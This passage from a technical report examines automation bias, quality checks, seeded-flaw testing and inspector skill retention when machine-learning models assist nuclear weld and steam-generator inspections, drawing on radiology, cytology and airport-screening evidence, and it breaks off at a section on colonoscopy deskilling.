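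At the Ginna plant in 2008, staff entered a weld incorrectly in the inspection list. The inspection company then examined it competently, but with a procedure meant for a different combination of steels. The company had historical data based on the right calibration block, and both its staff and the plant's reviewed the work, but nobody noticed the mismatch. Like the repeated misreading at Palisades, this resembles an error of commission, though the wrong advice came from people. Inspectors would therefore start using a model with a bias towards accepting its advice, because they already work in a system that encourages them to accept the paperwork.

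Working conditions also mattered. In 2012, analysts at the Shearon Harris plant missed an indication that reviewers found in the same recorded data the following year. NRC inspectors noted cramped quarters, noise, distraction and fatigue from long hours. Examiners told the researchers that interruptions could make them miss information in complex displays, and several said they restart a reading if interrupted. At Point Beach in 2011, an examiner working from memory left out scans that an updated procedure required, and did them only when NRC inspectors pointed out the omission. An inspector could similarly keep using habits learned on the previous version of a model.

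Sanquist and colleagues recommend changing working conditions instead of trying to fix the worker, by providing quiet rooms for analysis, enough time, and shifts that limit fatigue. Plants buy machine-learning tools partly to save time, but if a plant shortens the schedule by all the hours a model is expected to save, inspectors have no time left to check its output.

EPRI's *Human Factors in Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (2017) found very few cases in the previous decade in which qualified people failed to carry out a qualified ultrasonic procedure correctly, which gives less cause for worry about how often such errors occur. However, the report concentrates on manual inspection and can count only errors that someone discovered. It could not include the Palisades crack, which a leak exposed a year later. Ginna would not count either, because the examiner correctly carried out the wrong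 procedure. Researchers chose the NRC's incidents because something had gone wrong, so the incidents do not provide an error rate. They are useful mainly for showing how errors survive several rounds of checking.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Radiology has better numbers, because doctors can often establish later whether a patient had cancer. In Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). For each mammogram, a system they believed to be a new AI product suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

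| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures come from the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which points out that the experiment measured reactions to supposed AI advice, not to a real product. The drop is relative to cases in which the advice was right, not to unaided reading. If right suggestions helped at all, the radiologists would have scored below 80% unaided, and wrong advice did less harm than the full drop implies. A wrong category is also not the same as a missed cancer. Even so, very experienced readers trusted a system that was wrong in 30% of the later cases enough to be misled about half the time.

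AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment, published in July 2026, in which a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool. The 60 cases in the final analysis included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers unaided but only 39% with the tool, which shows how far having the tool can lower *u*.

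Surprisingly, in 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool, up from 21% without it. One published example suggests a reason. The tool marked three places on a healthy mammogram but gave them suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly reported something there without the tool, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, they were still following the tool, and a low score on a real cancer would reassure them just as much.

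Because readers may dismiss false marks, Chen's team recommends that suppliers set thresholds to reduce missed cancers. The team also recommends that suppliers avoid adding marks, but a supplier usually cannot do both by moving the threshold alone. Reading took a median of 34 seconds when the tool displayed four or more marks and 25 seconds when it displayed none. For inspections in which a missed crack could be catastrophic, the extra time is probably worthwhile if the plant budgets for it.

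### When assistance helps overall

Experiments that plant many errors in a tool's advice can make the tool look worse than it is. Gommers and colleagues' *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) tested an approved tool on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study, reports that the 12 radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy cases more accurately with the tool. The study found no evidence that the tool changed reading time, or that it changed the share of cancers found or the share of healthy women cleared at the radiologists' usual cut-off.

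Stein describes a larger experiment in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, clinicians were still 9.1 points below their unaided accuracy, and the improvement from the explanations was too small to distinguish from chance. Wrong advice did more harm per case than right advice did good, so the net effect on accuracy depended heavily on how often the advice was wrong.

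The crack example shows how those two effects balance. Suppose an inspector finds 90% of cracks unaided and reports 97% of those the model flags. Suppose also, borrowing the mammography figures, that the inspector would find 71% of the cracks the model misses when working alone, but only 39% when using the model. The model then has to flag at least 88% of cracks for the pair to match the unaided inspector. Without the drop from 71% to 39%, it would need to flag only 73%. Automation bias therefore raises the standard a tool must meet, but a model that flags 98% of cracks is still well above that standard, and the pair finds about 96%.

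That calculation assumes that the model performs as well in the plant as it did in testing. If the wrong probe or an unfamiliar weld reduces its detection rate to 60%, the pair finds 74% of cracks, far fewer than the inspector would have found alone. The inspector has no warning of this loss, because all they see is a shorter list of flags. Being able to recognise unsuitable data is therefore more useful than resolving to be sceptical in general.

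The result also depends on whether the user can check the advice independently. When Senoner and colleagues tested heat maps, factory workers could do this but radiologists often could not. A weld inspector can sometimes make the advice easier to check by looking at the same echo from another angle or asking for a new scan. An inspection procedure that allows time for this gives the inspector a real way to challenge the model's advice.

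### How far experience protects people

In the Dratsch experiment, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less than beginners, but the experienced radiologists were still 37 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. For beginners, the difference was 60 points.

Experience may protect people better against false marks than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless vessel, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each figure rests on only 30 readings, but the pattern makes sense, because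 someone who has seen many harmless variations can recognise another when a tool marks it.

When a tool misses a flaw, even an expert has no flag to assess. Bertović cites research in which more experienced professional pilots were less likely to notice problems that the automation had failed to report. This suggests that an experienced Level 2 inspector may be excellent at judging a tool's flags but poor at catching the flaws it misses. Experienced inspectors should therefore not be exempt from testing on unflagged data.

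Willingness to disagree may also matter. In Bertović's experiment with the aid, trainees who scored low on a risk-taking questionnaire accepted an average of 2.4 of the 4 wrong sizes and false calls, while those who scored high accepted 1.7. The questionnaire was only moderately reliable, and the groups did not differ on missing indications. Still, agreeing with a tool can feel safer, since an inspector who overrules it takes personal responsibility for the result. Bertović recommends encouraging inspectors to speak openly about inconsistencies, without encouraging them to break the procedure.

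### Warnings and training with planted errors

Warnings are easy to give but seem to have little effect. Bertović's two descriptions of the aid did not change how trainees rated it, though the descriptions were so similar that this is a weak test. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites stronger evidence from chest X-rays, where clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

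Making people feel accountable has produced mixed results. Stein reports that people who had internalised personal responsibility made fewer errors of both kinds, while having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. However, Bertović notes that making people accountable changed how students behaved but not how professional pilots did, perhaps because the pilots already felt responsible. Inspectors sign their reports and know what a missed crack could cause, so another reminder of their responsibility would probably add little.

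Training works better when inspectors experience the tool's failures. Bertović cites experiments in which people who experienced failures during training later checked more and spent longer looking for faults, while telling people that failures were possible was not enough. Stein reaches the same conclusion from aviation, but adds that such training reduces the bias without eliminating it. Neither says how many errors the training prevents.

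In a rough comparison from Bertović's data, trainees who caught the aid's first error early in the task accepted an average of 2.9 of the 7 planted errors, about 30% fewer than the 4.1 accepted by those who caught one later. They were no more likely to spoil correct entries. Some of the difference must arise because careful people catch errors sooner. But Bertović had randomised the order of the images, and trainees who met an error earlier tended to catch one earlier, so catching an error early may itself have helped.

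An inspection company could build on this by letting trainees use the actual model on recorded data that include some of its real misses. After the trainee has finished, the instructor should reveal each miss and explain why the model made it, since Bertović cites evidence that understanding the cause helps people decide when to rely on a tool. The exercise also needs long stretches in which the model is right, because trainees who see only failures would learn to distrust it and might then reject the flags they most need.

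### Reading the data before seeing the advice

When the model serves only as a second opinion, the remaining danger is that the inspector withdraws a correct finding. Stein reports that in studies of clinical decision support, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing automated advice.

Suppose that an inspector who works before seeing the model's output finds 71% of the cracks that the model misses, then withdraws one in ten of those findings because the model did not flag them. The inspector would still report 64%, compared with the 39% that mammogram readers achieved when they saw the tool's marks while reading. The figures come from different tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the order of work matters. Plants that use the model for screening cannot use this remedy.

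Reading first may also protect the interpretation more than the decision that follows. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside risk estimates, some of which were wrong. When they classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to match the estimate 19.4% of the time. An inspector might similarly identify an echo as a crack and then accept the weld because the model gave it a low score. Training exercises should therefore grade both the reading of the echo and the decision to accept or reject the weld.

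## How errors are caught in service

Errors can still occur in the plant after qualification and training. A technician may fit the wrong probe, the data may contain a type of crack that the model was never trained on, or an inspector may dismiss a correct flag late in a shift. An inspection company can catch some of these errors with checks during the work. Nuclear plants, airports and medical laboratories have used such checks for decades, often with older, rule-based software, and their experience shows which errors get through.

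### Checking the data before the model analyses them

Before the model runs, software or a Level 1 inspector can check that each file's component, probe, beam angle, gain, export settings and software version match the qualified conditions. A mismatch should stop the analysis. In tests by Sun and colleagues, leaving out one gain adjustment made a model miss most of the flawed images.

A worn probe, a dry patch or heavy noise won't show up in a file's list of settings, so the check has to measure the signal itself, for example by confirming that a reflector of known size returns an echo of the expected height. EPRI wrote a specification for checking the quality of eddy-current data from steam-generator tubes. The check runs while technicians are still collecting the data, so they can arrange to rescan a tube straight away if its data is poor.

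An input check cannot catch errors in the list it relies on. At Ginna, staff had entered a weld incorrectly in the inspection list, and a file collected to match that entry would have passed the check. Someone who knows the plant's materials and weld designs has to compare the list with the component. An input check also cannot detect an unfamiliar kind of crack in good data.

The procedure must state what happens to data that fail. In American laboratories that use computers to help read cervical smears, a person must examine the whole slide if the computer cannot select any part of it for review (Gutierrez, 2016, *Cytology Workload Issues*). The same rule would suit weld inspection if someone on site can read the data without the model.

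### What the number of false calls can reveal

ENIQ recommends watching the model's false-call rate closely, because sound material is so common that a rise in false calls should be the first sign of unfamiliar data.

The earlier example of a component with 10,000 regions, 5 of them flawed, shows how soon that sign can appear. The model normally flags 200 regions, or about 20 in every 1,000. If a new weld design doubled that rate, the model would flag about 40 of the first 1,000 regions, while chance alone would rarely push the number above 33. If the same change also cut the model's detection rate from 98% to 60%, it would flag three of the five flaws on average instead of nearly all of them, and inspectors wouldn't notice the missed flaws because they don't know how many there are.

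Nearly every flag in a plant is false, so the company can count flags as they appear, without waiting for inspectors to judge them. It should base its alarm limits on past inspections of similar components, because flags tend to cluster, for instance along an uneven weld bead, and their number therefore varies more than a calculation that treats them as independent would suggest.

ENIQ's argument covers only failures that produce more false calls, but in the gain test the model made no false calls. The company therefore also needs a lower limit on the number of flags, and enough data to make that limit meaningful. Finding no flags is a clear sign of trouble in a stretch of data where the model normally places 20, but if it normally places three, this will happen by chance about one time in twenty.

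The number of flags may also stay normal while the model misses every crack of a type it never learned, because it flags root beads as usual. Raising the threshold to remove unwanted flags can silence the alarm without solving the problem. A rise in flags may be harmless, or the component may really have more cracks. Whoever responds to the alarm must be able to examine the new flags, compare them with the last outage's data and work out the cause, and must have the authority to stop the analysis in the meantime.

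### Rereading a sample of unflagged data

When a model is used for screening, nobody reads the data it leaves unflagged. If flaws are rare, having an inspector read a random sample of that data as a safeguard is much less informative than it seems.

Suppose the inspector rereads 300 unflagged regions and finds no flaws. If 1% of unflagged regions were flawed, a sample of 300 would contain no flaw only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the flaw rate is below about 1%, assuming the inspector recognises every flaw in the sample.

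Only one region in 2,000 (0.05%) was flawed to begin with, so even a model that missed every flaw would leave a flaw rate of about 0.05% in the unflagged data, a twentieth of the 1% limit the sample establishes. To show that the rate was below one in 2,000, the inspector would need to find no flaws in about 6,000 unflagged regions, and that would show only that the model was better than one that never flags a flaw. To show that the model misses fewer than about one flaw in ten, the inspector would need about 60,000 unflagged regions with no flaws, which means combining the results of many inspections.

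The table gives the chance that a random sample of the 9,800 unflagged regions contains a missed flaw.

| Regions reread | If the model missed one flaw | If the model missed all five |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 14% |
| 980 | 10% | 41% |
| 4,900 | 50% | 97% |

With a sample of 300, the company would miss a complete breakdown of the model about six times in seven. In practice it would miss one more often, because the inspector will overlook some of the flaws in the sample.

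Choosing the regions deliberately can make rereading more likely to include a missed crack. If half of all missed cracks are among the 300 unflagged regions with the highest scores, rereading those regions gives a 50% chance of including a particular missed crack, compared with 3% for a random 300. Places where similar plants have found cracks are also good candidates. A company should still choose some regions at random, because a deliberate selection cannot show how the model performs on the rest, and random rereading may expose common problems such as dry patches. The inspector who does the rereading needs to be fully competent at inspecting without the tool, because these regions have no flags.

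### Speed limits, tests and rescreening in cervical cytology

Sampling works better in cervical cytology, where abnormal slides are much more common than cracks in a reactor. Cytotechnologists examine smears of cells under a microscope for changes that may lead to cancer. *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012) describes a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* report on several women harmed by missed abnormalities. People at some of the laboratories involved were reading about 200 slides a day or more. Congress passed a law the next year, and since 1993 the rules have limited each person to 100 slides a day.

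Gutierrez, who was at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that the limit of 100 rests on expert opinion and applies to a working day of at least eight hours. A supervisor sets each cytotechnologist's limit according to ability. Laboratories have also used FDA-approved computer systems since 2003. The computer selects small areas of the slide, called fields of view, for the cytotechnologist to check. If all of them look normal and the sample is adequate, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative without looking at the rest, much as an inspector does in screening use. If any field looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist must examine the whole slide.

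These systems made the speed limit harder to apply. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, gives separate limits of 200 and 170 computer-assisted slides a day. In 2010, the FDA found that laboratories were counting slides inconsistently and told them to use one method:

| What the cytotechnologist examines | Counts as | Time allowed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
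| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

A cytotechnologist who never needs to examine a whole slide may therefore still read 200 a day. If one slide in ten needs both reviews, each slide counts as 0.6 on average and the limit is 166. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, argues that such speeds are too high for most people and that faster reading cancels out the extra abnormalities the computer helps them find. Plants face the same trade-off when they shorten an inspection schedule because they have bought a model. The cytology method at least allows more time for difficult cases, unlike a fixed number of flags per hour.

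New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) sets stricter rules. The state now allows 80 cervical slides a day, although a draft from August 2026 would raise this to 100. Laboratories must reassess each person's limit at least every six months, or every three months during the first year with a computer-assisted system. A pathologist, supervisor or experienced cytotechnologist must also re-examine 10% of the slides that cytotechnologists call negative. The state's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed that the re-examined slides include some from patients at higher risk, and that they count towards the checker's own daily limit. Inspection companies could also count re-examinations towards a daily limit, so that checking isn't added to a full day's work.

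A rough calculation shows why the 10% sample is useful. Suppose a cytotechnologist calls 15,000 slides negative in a year and one in 200 of those is abnormal. The 1,500 re-examined slides would contain about seven or eight of these errors, enough for a supervisor to notice a problem. In the crack example, only about one in 98,000 unflagged regions contains a missed flaw, so a sample of 1,500 regions would nearly always contain none.

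Federal rules also require people who read cervical slides to take a test every year, according to eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* (2026). Each person examines ten slides in up to two hours and must score at least 90%. Anyone who fails takes another ten-slide test within 45 days after the laboratory learns of the failure. After a second failure, the laboratory must provide training and have all the person's slides re-examined until that person passes a 20-slide test. Anyone who fails the 20-slide test must stop reading cervical slides at once and can resume only after 35 hours of further education and another 20-slide test.

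These graduated consequences are the best part of the scheme because they protect patients before anyone loses their job. The test is weak, however. If every slide counted equally, someone who is right on only 80% of slides would have about a 61% chance of passing one of the first two tests. Candidates also have 12 minutes per slide, compared with less than five when they work a full day at the workload limit. Because they have more time and know they are being tested, they may perform better than they normally do.

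### Seeded flaws

Seeding flaws avoids both problems by making the test part of ordinary work. A company inserts known flaws into the data and counts how many the inspectors report, so it no longer has to wait for rare real flaws. If one region in 2,000 contained a real flaw, an inspector would have to read about 58,000 regions to come across the 29 flaws needed to show a POD of at least 90%.

When a company inserts a flaw to test an inspection, what it tests depends on when it inserts the flaw and whether the flaw is flagged. Inserting the flaw before the model runs tests the model and the inspector together. Adding a flagged flaw afterwards tests only the inspector's judgement of flags. To test whether an inspector who reads everything will catch flaws the model misses, the company must add a flaw without a flag.

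Stored flaws may also fail to reveal that a technician has set the gain wrongly. A flaw copied from last year's scan may still carry that scan's correct gain, so the model will flag it as usual. To catch the error, technicians can scan a reference block with a real notch at the start and end of each shift, because the notch's signal passes through the same probe, cable, settings and software as the plant's data.

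Seeded flaws also differ from the flaws the inspection is meant to find. The company can seed only types it already knows about, and a digitally inserted flaw may have unnatural edges or too little noise. Seeding makes flaws more common as well. If one region in a hundred contains a seeded flaw, the rate rises from one in 2,000 to about one in 95. Inspectors will probably search more carefully as a result, which is welcome, but the measured performance then holds only while the seeding continues.

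Someone who does not read the data must keep the list of seeded flaws and remove those flaws from the report, or the plant may repair sound metal. An inspector must then reread the original data at each of those places, in case a seeded flaw hid a real one. The person who chooses the flaws needs Level 3 knowledge of what could go wrong in the component and where the model is weak.

### Threat image projection at airports

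Airports have used seeding on a large scale through threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat is artificial. If it is, the screener examines the image again without it. If not, staff search the bag. In the European Union, a screener whose score falls below a set level must have more training.

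Buser and colleagues analysed four years of data from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners, to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is usually considered enough for a first impression, but decisions that affect someone's job need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

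In the first half-year, about 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. By the eighth half-year, the same reliability required 189 images, and a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728, more than any screener saw in those six months. The images distinguished less well between screeners because nearly all of them were scoring well. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. The researchers could not tell which. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

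An inspector who encountered four seeded flaws in each of two outages a year would need more than 12 years to see 100. Inspection companies should therefore use seeded flaws mainly to judge a whole team or procedure, and should not rank or punish individual inspectors on the results. They can still retrain an inspector who misses a flaw, because showing someone a mistake they made doesn't require statistics.

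The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The researchers used 1,184 tests to compare screeners' performance on projected and real threats. Screeners who did better on projected images were more likely to find the smuggled items, and their odds of success rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in the projection score. But screeners found only 79% of the items, less than their scores on projected images would suggest. Buser and colleagues cite earlier work in which screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. A seeding score is therefore good for comparing teams or following one team over time, but it probably overstates the share of real flaws they find.

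Screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no artificial threat, which is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to continue covert tests. The airport also could not measure false alarms properly by projecting single objects into X-ray images of bags. Some systems instead insert complete, prepared images, including images of harmless bags, which staff can check for realism beforehand. The X-ray machines in the study had no automatic explosive detection, so the findings do not show how screeners treat a threat that software has failed to mark.

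### Two analysis teams for steam-generator tubes

The nuclear industry already seeds complete recordings of flawed tubes into eddy-current data from steam generators. It combines this with automated analysis and two separate readings, so these inspections are the closest precedent for work with a machine-learning model.

A steam generator is a heat exchanger whose thin tubes keep the reactor's radioactive water apart from the water that makes steam for the turbine. At Comanche Peak in Texas, each of the first unit's four steam generators had 4,578 tubes with walls about 1.1 mm thick (NRC, 2003). Technicians pass a bobbin probe, a coil that induces eddy currents in the wall, through the full length of each tube. If the signal looks suspicious, they check that spot for a crack with a slower, rotating probe.

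Most procedures require two parties to analyse the data and a third to review the results independently, according to Quality Magazine's *Advancing NDT Analysis*. An NRC research programme simulated the process with 11 teams, each with a primary, a secondary and a resolution analyst who reported separately. Software often does one of the readings. Zetec (2016), which sells such software, cites a 2015 EPRI survey in which more than 95% of plants used automated analysis for the secondary reading.

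This arrangement can fail when both analysts follow the same flawed reporting criteria, as they did at Comanche Peak. In September 2002, the plant shut down a week early for refuelling because a tube was leaking. The crack was about 23 mm long and went through roughly 90% of the wall over most of that length. The 2001 data contained a clear signal at the same place, but neither the primary nor the secondary analyst had reported it because it fell outside the written criteria.

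The plant widened its criteria and had the tubes analysed again, with software doing the primary reading and people the secondary one. It eventually identified about 20 flaws in the spans of tube between supports:

| Which reading detected the flaw | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Both the software and the analysts | 5 |
| Only one of them | 7 |
| Neither | 8 |

Both readings found five of the flaws, and seven more were found by only one reading. If the software and the analysts had missed flaws independently, the number missed by both would equal the number found only by the software times the number found only by the analysts, divided by the number found by both. The NRC does not say how the seven were split, but even three and four, the split that gives the highest estimate, gives only 3 × 4 / 5, or 2.4. In fact, both readings missed at least eight. Some flaws were evidently hard for both, and the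 software in particular tended to miss signals below its threshold of 0.2 volts. The plant found those eight by luck, when it used the rotating probe on the same stretch of tube for another reason. A different inspection technique was therefore a better check than a second reading of the same data.

The NRC recommends comparing the two teams' findings during the inspection. At Comanche Peak, the two readings found 12 flaws in total, but only 5 appeared in both, which was itself a warning. A company that uses a model could make the same comparison if the second reader does not see the model's flags. It should investigate a poor match, but should not take a good match as proof that few flaws remain, because both readings may be missing the same ones.

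After retraining its analysts, the plant did a third reading by hand and found more flaws. Two of them had appeared in the earlier readings, but nobody had followed them up because the signals seemed unchanged since 1999. Two qualified analysts then worked together through all the data back to the first in-service inspection. They could use their own judgement as well as the written criteria for change, and they found three more flaws. Judging change over several years is a separate skill that neither a model nor an examination limited to single scans will test.

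The NRC also suggests inserting data from a "Judas" tube, which contains known flaws, so that analysts can't tell it from the data they are inspecting. Comanche Peak used a tube with flaws that both readings had missed. Such data avoids the artificial look of many airport images and concentrates on hard-to-detect flaws, but it can't represent a kind of damage that has never occurred. NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data* warns that plants which use software in place of human inspectors may have difficulty detecting new forms of damage or other changes, such as moved supports. That is a good reason to keep a person as one of the two readers.

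### Rejected flags and disputed calls

At Braidwood in Illinois, two teams each used their own automated system, and people reviewed the results. In 2009, the primary team's software flagged a distorted signal near the bottom of a tube, and the analyst accepted the flag. A rotating probe then indicated that a loose object had worn through 73% of the tube wall, according to the NRC (2010). The plant's rules required plugging any tube with a flaw 40% or more of the way through the wall.

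The same software had flagged the same place in 2006 and 2007, but an analyst rejected the flag both times, so nobody investigated. The secondary team's software never flagged the distorted signal. In 2006 it marked a possible loose part there, but an analyst rejected that too. The plant concluded that it should have plugged the tube in 2007. The danger was smaller than the 73% figure suggests, because the tube held in a pressure test and another measuring technique would have given a much smaller depth.

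In many inspections, disagreements between the primary and secondary teams go to a third analyst. At Braidwood in 2007, the primary analyst rejected a software flag and the secondary software did not raise one, so both teams reported the tube as sound and there was no disagreement to review. A procedure for disputed calls must therefore treat a rejected flag as a disagreement between the model and the inspector, and require a second qualified person to review it.

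Having a second person review the rejected flags is also an efficient use of time. In the earlier screening example, the inspector wrongly dismisses 29 cracks in a thousand. If the reviewer catches half of these, the inspection finds about 15 more cracks from reading only about 2% of the data, whereas reading the other 98% found only 10 more.

The reviewer needs more than the first inspector's opinion. Braidwood changed its guidelines to require analysts to look at a distorted signal at every available test frequency before deciding whether it needs further investigation. An ultrasonic inspector could likewise be required to check an echo from a second angle and record why it is harmless. If the inspector and the reviewer still disagree, a new scan or another technique should settle the matter where possible, and until then the plant should treat the indication as a flaw. Seniority is a poor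 way to decide, since experienced people had rejected the signals at Palisades for years.

The outcome should also be used to update the other checks. Braidwood added the lesson to its analysts' site-specific training and tests, and required its screening software to identify the signal as well. A company with a machine-learning model can add each confirmed mistake to its seeded flaws and its next requalification, but it should keep some of these mistakes out of the training data.

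### After a software change

A new version of the model needs requalification, which can catch a loss of detection before it affects a plant. The old alarm limits for the number of flags and the earlier results with seeded flaws apply only to the previous version, so the company has to restart its monitoring. It could adopt New York's rule for cytology and assess inspectors every three months during the first year.

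Because both versions are frozen, the company can run them on the same recordings from the last outage and be sure that any difference comes from the software. An inspector should then read every region that only one version flags. If the new version drops 50 of the old one's 200 flags and adds 10, the inspector has 60 regions to read. Because plant data contain few cracks, this comparison mostly reveals changes in false calls, so the company must also run both versions on its collection of confirmed flaws. If the new version flags a real crack that the old one missed, inspectors should look for similar cracks in the recordings from other components and earlier outages.

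Some changes do not need full trials. ENIQ accepts that earlier evidence may sometimes be enough when a system has worked in similar settings and the company can show that its input data have not changed. The FDA took a similar view of a new microscope for one of the cytology systems, approved in 2012. The microscope had a touch screen and a map of the selected fields, but the same image processor chose those fields. The FDA considered the changes minor and did not require new studies of workload.

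That was reasonable for the computer's choices, but a new display can change how quickly people work and where they look. A later government study timed 102 cytotechnologists and analysed the new microscope separately from the older equipment. An inspection company that changes only the display need not requalify the model's detection, but it should have inspectors repeat a short exercise with seeded flaws. If inspectors are supposed to read all the data, the exercise should include some flaws that the model has not flagged.

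## How inspectors keep the skill to judge without the tool

Inspectors must be able to read data without the model to recheck what it didn't flag, review rejected flags and carry on when it fails. They have mostly learned to do this at work, by examining a lot of sound metal. EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026) describes how they must stay focused for long periods on large volumes of mostly normal data. The work is dull, but it teaches them how much the echoes from sound welds vary, and so which echoes are unusual.

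Screening with a model removes most of this reading. Reading one reactor-head penetration in full takes about 90 minutes, compared with about four minutes using the model. A trainee who reads 60 penetrations therefore gains 90 hours of experience without the model and four hours with it. If a certification scheme counts hours, a trainee using the model would have to read the flags from 1,350 penetrations to log 90 hours. If the scheme counts completed inspections, it could certify someone who has seen about 2% of the data.

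### Whether hours spent on flagged data count

American nuclear rules measure inspectors' experience in hours. EPRI's *Technical Basis for Nondestructive Examination Experience Requirements for ASME Section XI* (2021) compares the hours Appendix VII of the ASME code then required with a change the NRC had proposed that March, and adds its own estimate.

| Ultrasonic certificate | Hours required in 2021 | NRC's 2021 proposal | EPRI's estimate |
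|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | 250 | 175 | None |
| Level II, after Level I | 800 | 720 | 542 |
| Level III, after Level II | 4,200 to 8,400, depending on education | No change | 1,246 |

Appendix VII defines experience as performing the skill activities that CP-189 lists for each level. For Level II, these include calibrating equipment, conducting tests, and interpreting and evaluating results under an approved procedure. If that procedure includes the model, an analyst who judges the model's flags is interpreting and evaluating results, so the hours would seem to count in full. The 2006 edition of CP-189 has a narrower definition, which covers work that results in "the acquisition of knowledge and skill". That definition would let an employer refuse hours that teach little, but EPRI points out that Appendix VII does not use it.

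The renewal rules do not ensure that inspectors keep this skill either. Under BINDT's points scheme, an inspector could apparently spend five years reviewing data flagged by the tool and renew without once searching a complete recording. The first test without the tool would be the practical examination after ten years.

Logged hours have overstated practice before. Under an old provision of SNT-TC-1A, an inspector who spent three hours on each of four test methods in a 12-hour day could claim 12 hours for each method. A candidate could therefore log 800 hours of ultrasonic testing after doing only 200. ASME dropped the provision in 1992, but EPRI thinks many American plants probably kept using it until well into the 2000s.

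In the earlier example, one flagged region in 40 contained a flaw, against one in 2,000 overall, and the harmless flags tend to be the echoes that most resemble cracks. An hour spent on flagged data therefore probably gives more practice in judging echoes than an hour of ordinary reading, but it gives no practice in searching for them. It would be sensible to record hours on flagged data separately from hours of ordinary reading and require a minimum of each. Employers must already record the activity as well as the hours for Appendix VII, so this would add one entry to an existing form.

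### Which practice builds skill

EPRI's team and a group of specialists from utilities and inspection companies estimated how many hours an ultrasonic inspector needs to become proficient. They listed the tasks in the job, judged how long each one takes and how many times a person must repeat it, and added up the hours. The total for Level II is 542 hours, of which 453 are technical. The total for Level III is 1,246 hours, more than half of which are for administrative and general work, such as reviewing procedures and reports.

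These figures are expert opinion. Nobody trained groups of inspectors for different lengths of time and tested them. The industry also had an interest in a low estimate, since EPRI did the work to support changing requirements that it considered onerous. The estimate also leaves out specialised examinations, such as those of reactor-head penetrations, where the first qualified model is in use.

The study is more persuasive about why feedback makes an hour of practice useful. In a plant, an inspector who dismisses an echo hardly ever learns whether that was right, because nobody cuts the weld open. In a laboratory, the instructor knows where the flaws are, and an inspector who misses one can scan again. Inspectors EPRI interviewed in earlier research asked for more feedback of this kind.

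EPRI estimates that candidates could gain about 77% of the Level II hours in a laboratory. It recommends a limit of 45%, because a plant presents problems that a laboratory is unlikely to reproduce. It also recommends at least a year at Level I and two years at Level II, so that candidates don't cram the hours into a few months and forget what they learned.

The NRC has been more cautious about letting laboratory hours replace field experience. In 2011, ASME offered Level II candidates a route with only 80 hours in the field, plus 320 laboratory hours of practice on flawed specimens and a performance demonstration. The NRC did not let plants use it. In 2021, the NRC proposed keeping the 320 laboratory hours and the demonstration but requiring 400 hours in the field.

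This is mildly reassuring for work with a model, because the hours the model removes are those with the least feedback. A trainee could replace some of them with practice on recorded data whose flaws are known, but a laboratory cannot easily reproduce the variety of sound metal in a plant.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

Nobody seems to have measured whether weld inspectors lose skill after using a model. The nearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

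*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares examinations without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations on the days without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

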